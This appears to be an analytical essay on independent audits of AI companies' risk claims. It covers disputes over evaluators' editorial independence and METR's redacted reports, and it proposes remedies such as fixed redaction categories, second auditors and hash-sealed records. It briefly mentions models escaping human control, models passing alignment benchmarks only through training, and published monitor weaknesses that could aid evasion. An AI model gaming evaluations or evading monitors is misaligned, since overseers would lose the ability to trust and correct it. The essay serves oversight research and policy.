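In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. One of them said that Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR's resident team could publish without prior approval.

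Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The sources for the talks are anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

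The companies were also discussing how to stop trade secrets from leaking between rivals. One idea was to have company employees observe resident evaluators at work, which might discourage staff from speaking openly to them. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once, but that would rule out the people best placed to compare the companies' unredacted evidence.

In a 14 October post on its approach to risk assessment, METR proposed minimum terms that include openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Under this approach, METR had the right in November to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right fully. Its terms ensure that readers learn when evidence is missing, but not that they can see it.

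### Whether evidence or standards should come first

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise, and she thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are far too general. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to.

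She therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy and test them. Scientists outside the industry, who don't gain from faster development as employees do, could take part in setting standards. Anyone could assess the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

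She accepts that full transparency isn't possible. For the Hugging Face report, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks someone who reads that report carefully can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR judged that its November report fell short of evidence transparency.

People who want standards now can reply that companies won't publish this evidence unless someone makes them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which calls for evaluators to control their findings and be protected from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues also propose putting such terms into standard contracts.

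The November case supports this reply, because METR wanted to publish its evidence and Anthropic had the right to stop it. Cotra's argument is most convincing about technical standards, such as how good a company's monitoring of its agents has to be, because nobody can set a sensible minimum without knowing what works. But a rule limiting what companies may redact doesn't require that knowledge, and auditors can already verify some simple claims, such as which checkpoint customers are using. The two sides could therefore agree to adopt rules on access and publication first and leave most technical standards until there is more evidence.

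Cotra's first benefit also strengthens McCandlish's defence, which is a harder problem for her. She says that companies learn about rivals' work mainly from what those rivals publish. If so, they would learn as readily from published evidence about faster research as about better monitoring. The case for publication is therefore stronger for audits of safeguards and incidents than for audits of how a company speeds up its research. But even for safeguards, publishing a detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses could help someone evade it.

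### Four ways to make redacted audits easier to check

One remedy is to set the redaction categories in advance. CNA lists categories such as customer data for METR's resident team at Anthropic. The reason Anthropic gave in November was much broader: to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Almost anything about how a company does research could fit that description. Narrow categories would help only if the company couldn't add a broad one whenever a finding was awkward, so someone other than the company should settle disputes.

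For a series of audits, the categories could also require the company to replace a secret number instead of deleting it. If a company won't reveal how much computing power it uses, it could publish each quarter's figure relative to the first quarter, which is set to 100. Readers could then follow growth from one audit to the next without learning the actual amount, as long as the base never changed.

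Auditors can also describe what is missing, as METR did in November. It would be more useful if they also gave their conclusion twice, once based on all the evidence and once on only the published part. If their estimates of a speed-up were 2.0 and 1.9, readers would know that the redactions had made little difference, but if they were 2.0 and 1.3, readers would have to take most of the finding on trust. Publishing both estimates wouldn't reveal which techniques were involved, though a company might object if only one secret could explain the gap.

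A second auditor with the same access could check whether the first judged the hidden evidence well. Suppose each auditor is right 80% of the time about whether a company has crossed a threshold, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, they will be right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds nothing. The second auditor should therefore reach a view before seeing the first one's. Another eleven-week assessment would be expensive, and few people are available to do it.

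In a quicker version, the second auditor reads only the full report and the public one, then says whether the public one is a fair summary. METR has done this for Anthropic's own reports. In October 2025, METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot risk report and commented on Anthropic's redaction decisions. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted that it had seen five passages missing from the public version. METR also found an understatement when it compared the two August reports. A government institute, for example, could check METR's own 100-page report in the same way. This would take days instead of months, but it wouldn't reveal evidence that METR had missed.

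The last remedy is to seal the full record and open it later. The auditor would give it to a body outside the company and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. Changing even one character of the record would change the code, so nobody could alter it unnoticed before it was opened. The US Federal Reserve also delays disclosure, publishing full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. AI techniques probably lose their commercial value in less than five years, so a delay of one or two years might be enough.

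Sealed records would be opened too late to stop a dangerous decision. They would still be useful because auditors would know that others would eventually check their reasoning, and later researchers could link old audits properly. A serious incident could trigger an early opening. Before the audit began, the company would have to give up its right to object to the opening, because it would be most tempted to object when the record was embarrassing. A hash can't show that the record was complete when it was sealed. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, a record sealed after the second visit would have lacked some of the transcripts.

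Fixed categories and a second reader seem the best place to start, because they could improve the next report and need little extra work. Sealing also takes little work, but nobody can judge the results for a year or more.

### How to tell whether the remedies work

Auditors could test fixed categories by listing their 20 most informative pieces of evidence before the company sees the report, then publishing how many remain after its review. In November, less than half of METR's most informative evidence did. If 16 of 20 remained under narrower categories, the new rules would be helping. The auditors would have to make the list first, because otherwise they might decide afterwards that whatever the company had removed wasn't very important.

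An experiment could test whether the public report describes missing evidence well enough. Researchers would randomly assign 20 experts to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement and another 20 to read the public one. Each expert would estimate the chance that the company had crossed its threshold. If the average estimate was 60% for the full report and 40% for the public one, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each group, the difference would be about three times its standard error. This would mean that the redactions were misleading readers, even if every sentence in the public report was true.

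Reviewers could eventually test the auditors' judgement directly by opening sealed records. If they opened 20 and found that the evidence supported every published conclusion, the overall share of unsupported conclusions could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper bound). Finding even one clearly unsupported conclusion would be informative, especially if the second auditor had approved it.

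To check the series as a whole, a team that took no part in the audits could try to link two of them using only the public reports, then repeat the work with the sealed records. If the public reports suggested that a company had sped up by 30% between the audits but the sealed records showed no speedup, as in the example with ten measures, the redactions would have created the trend.
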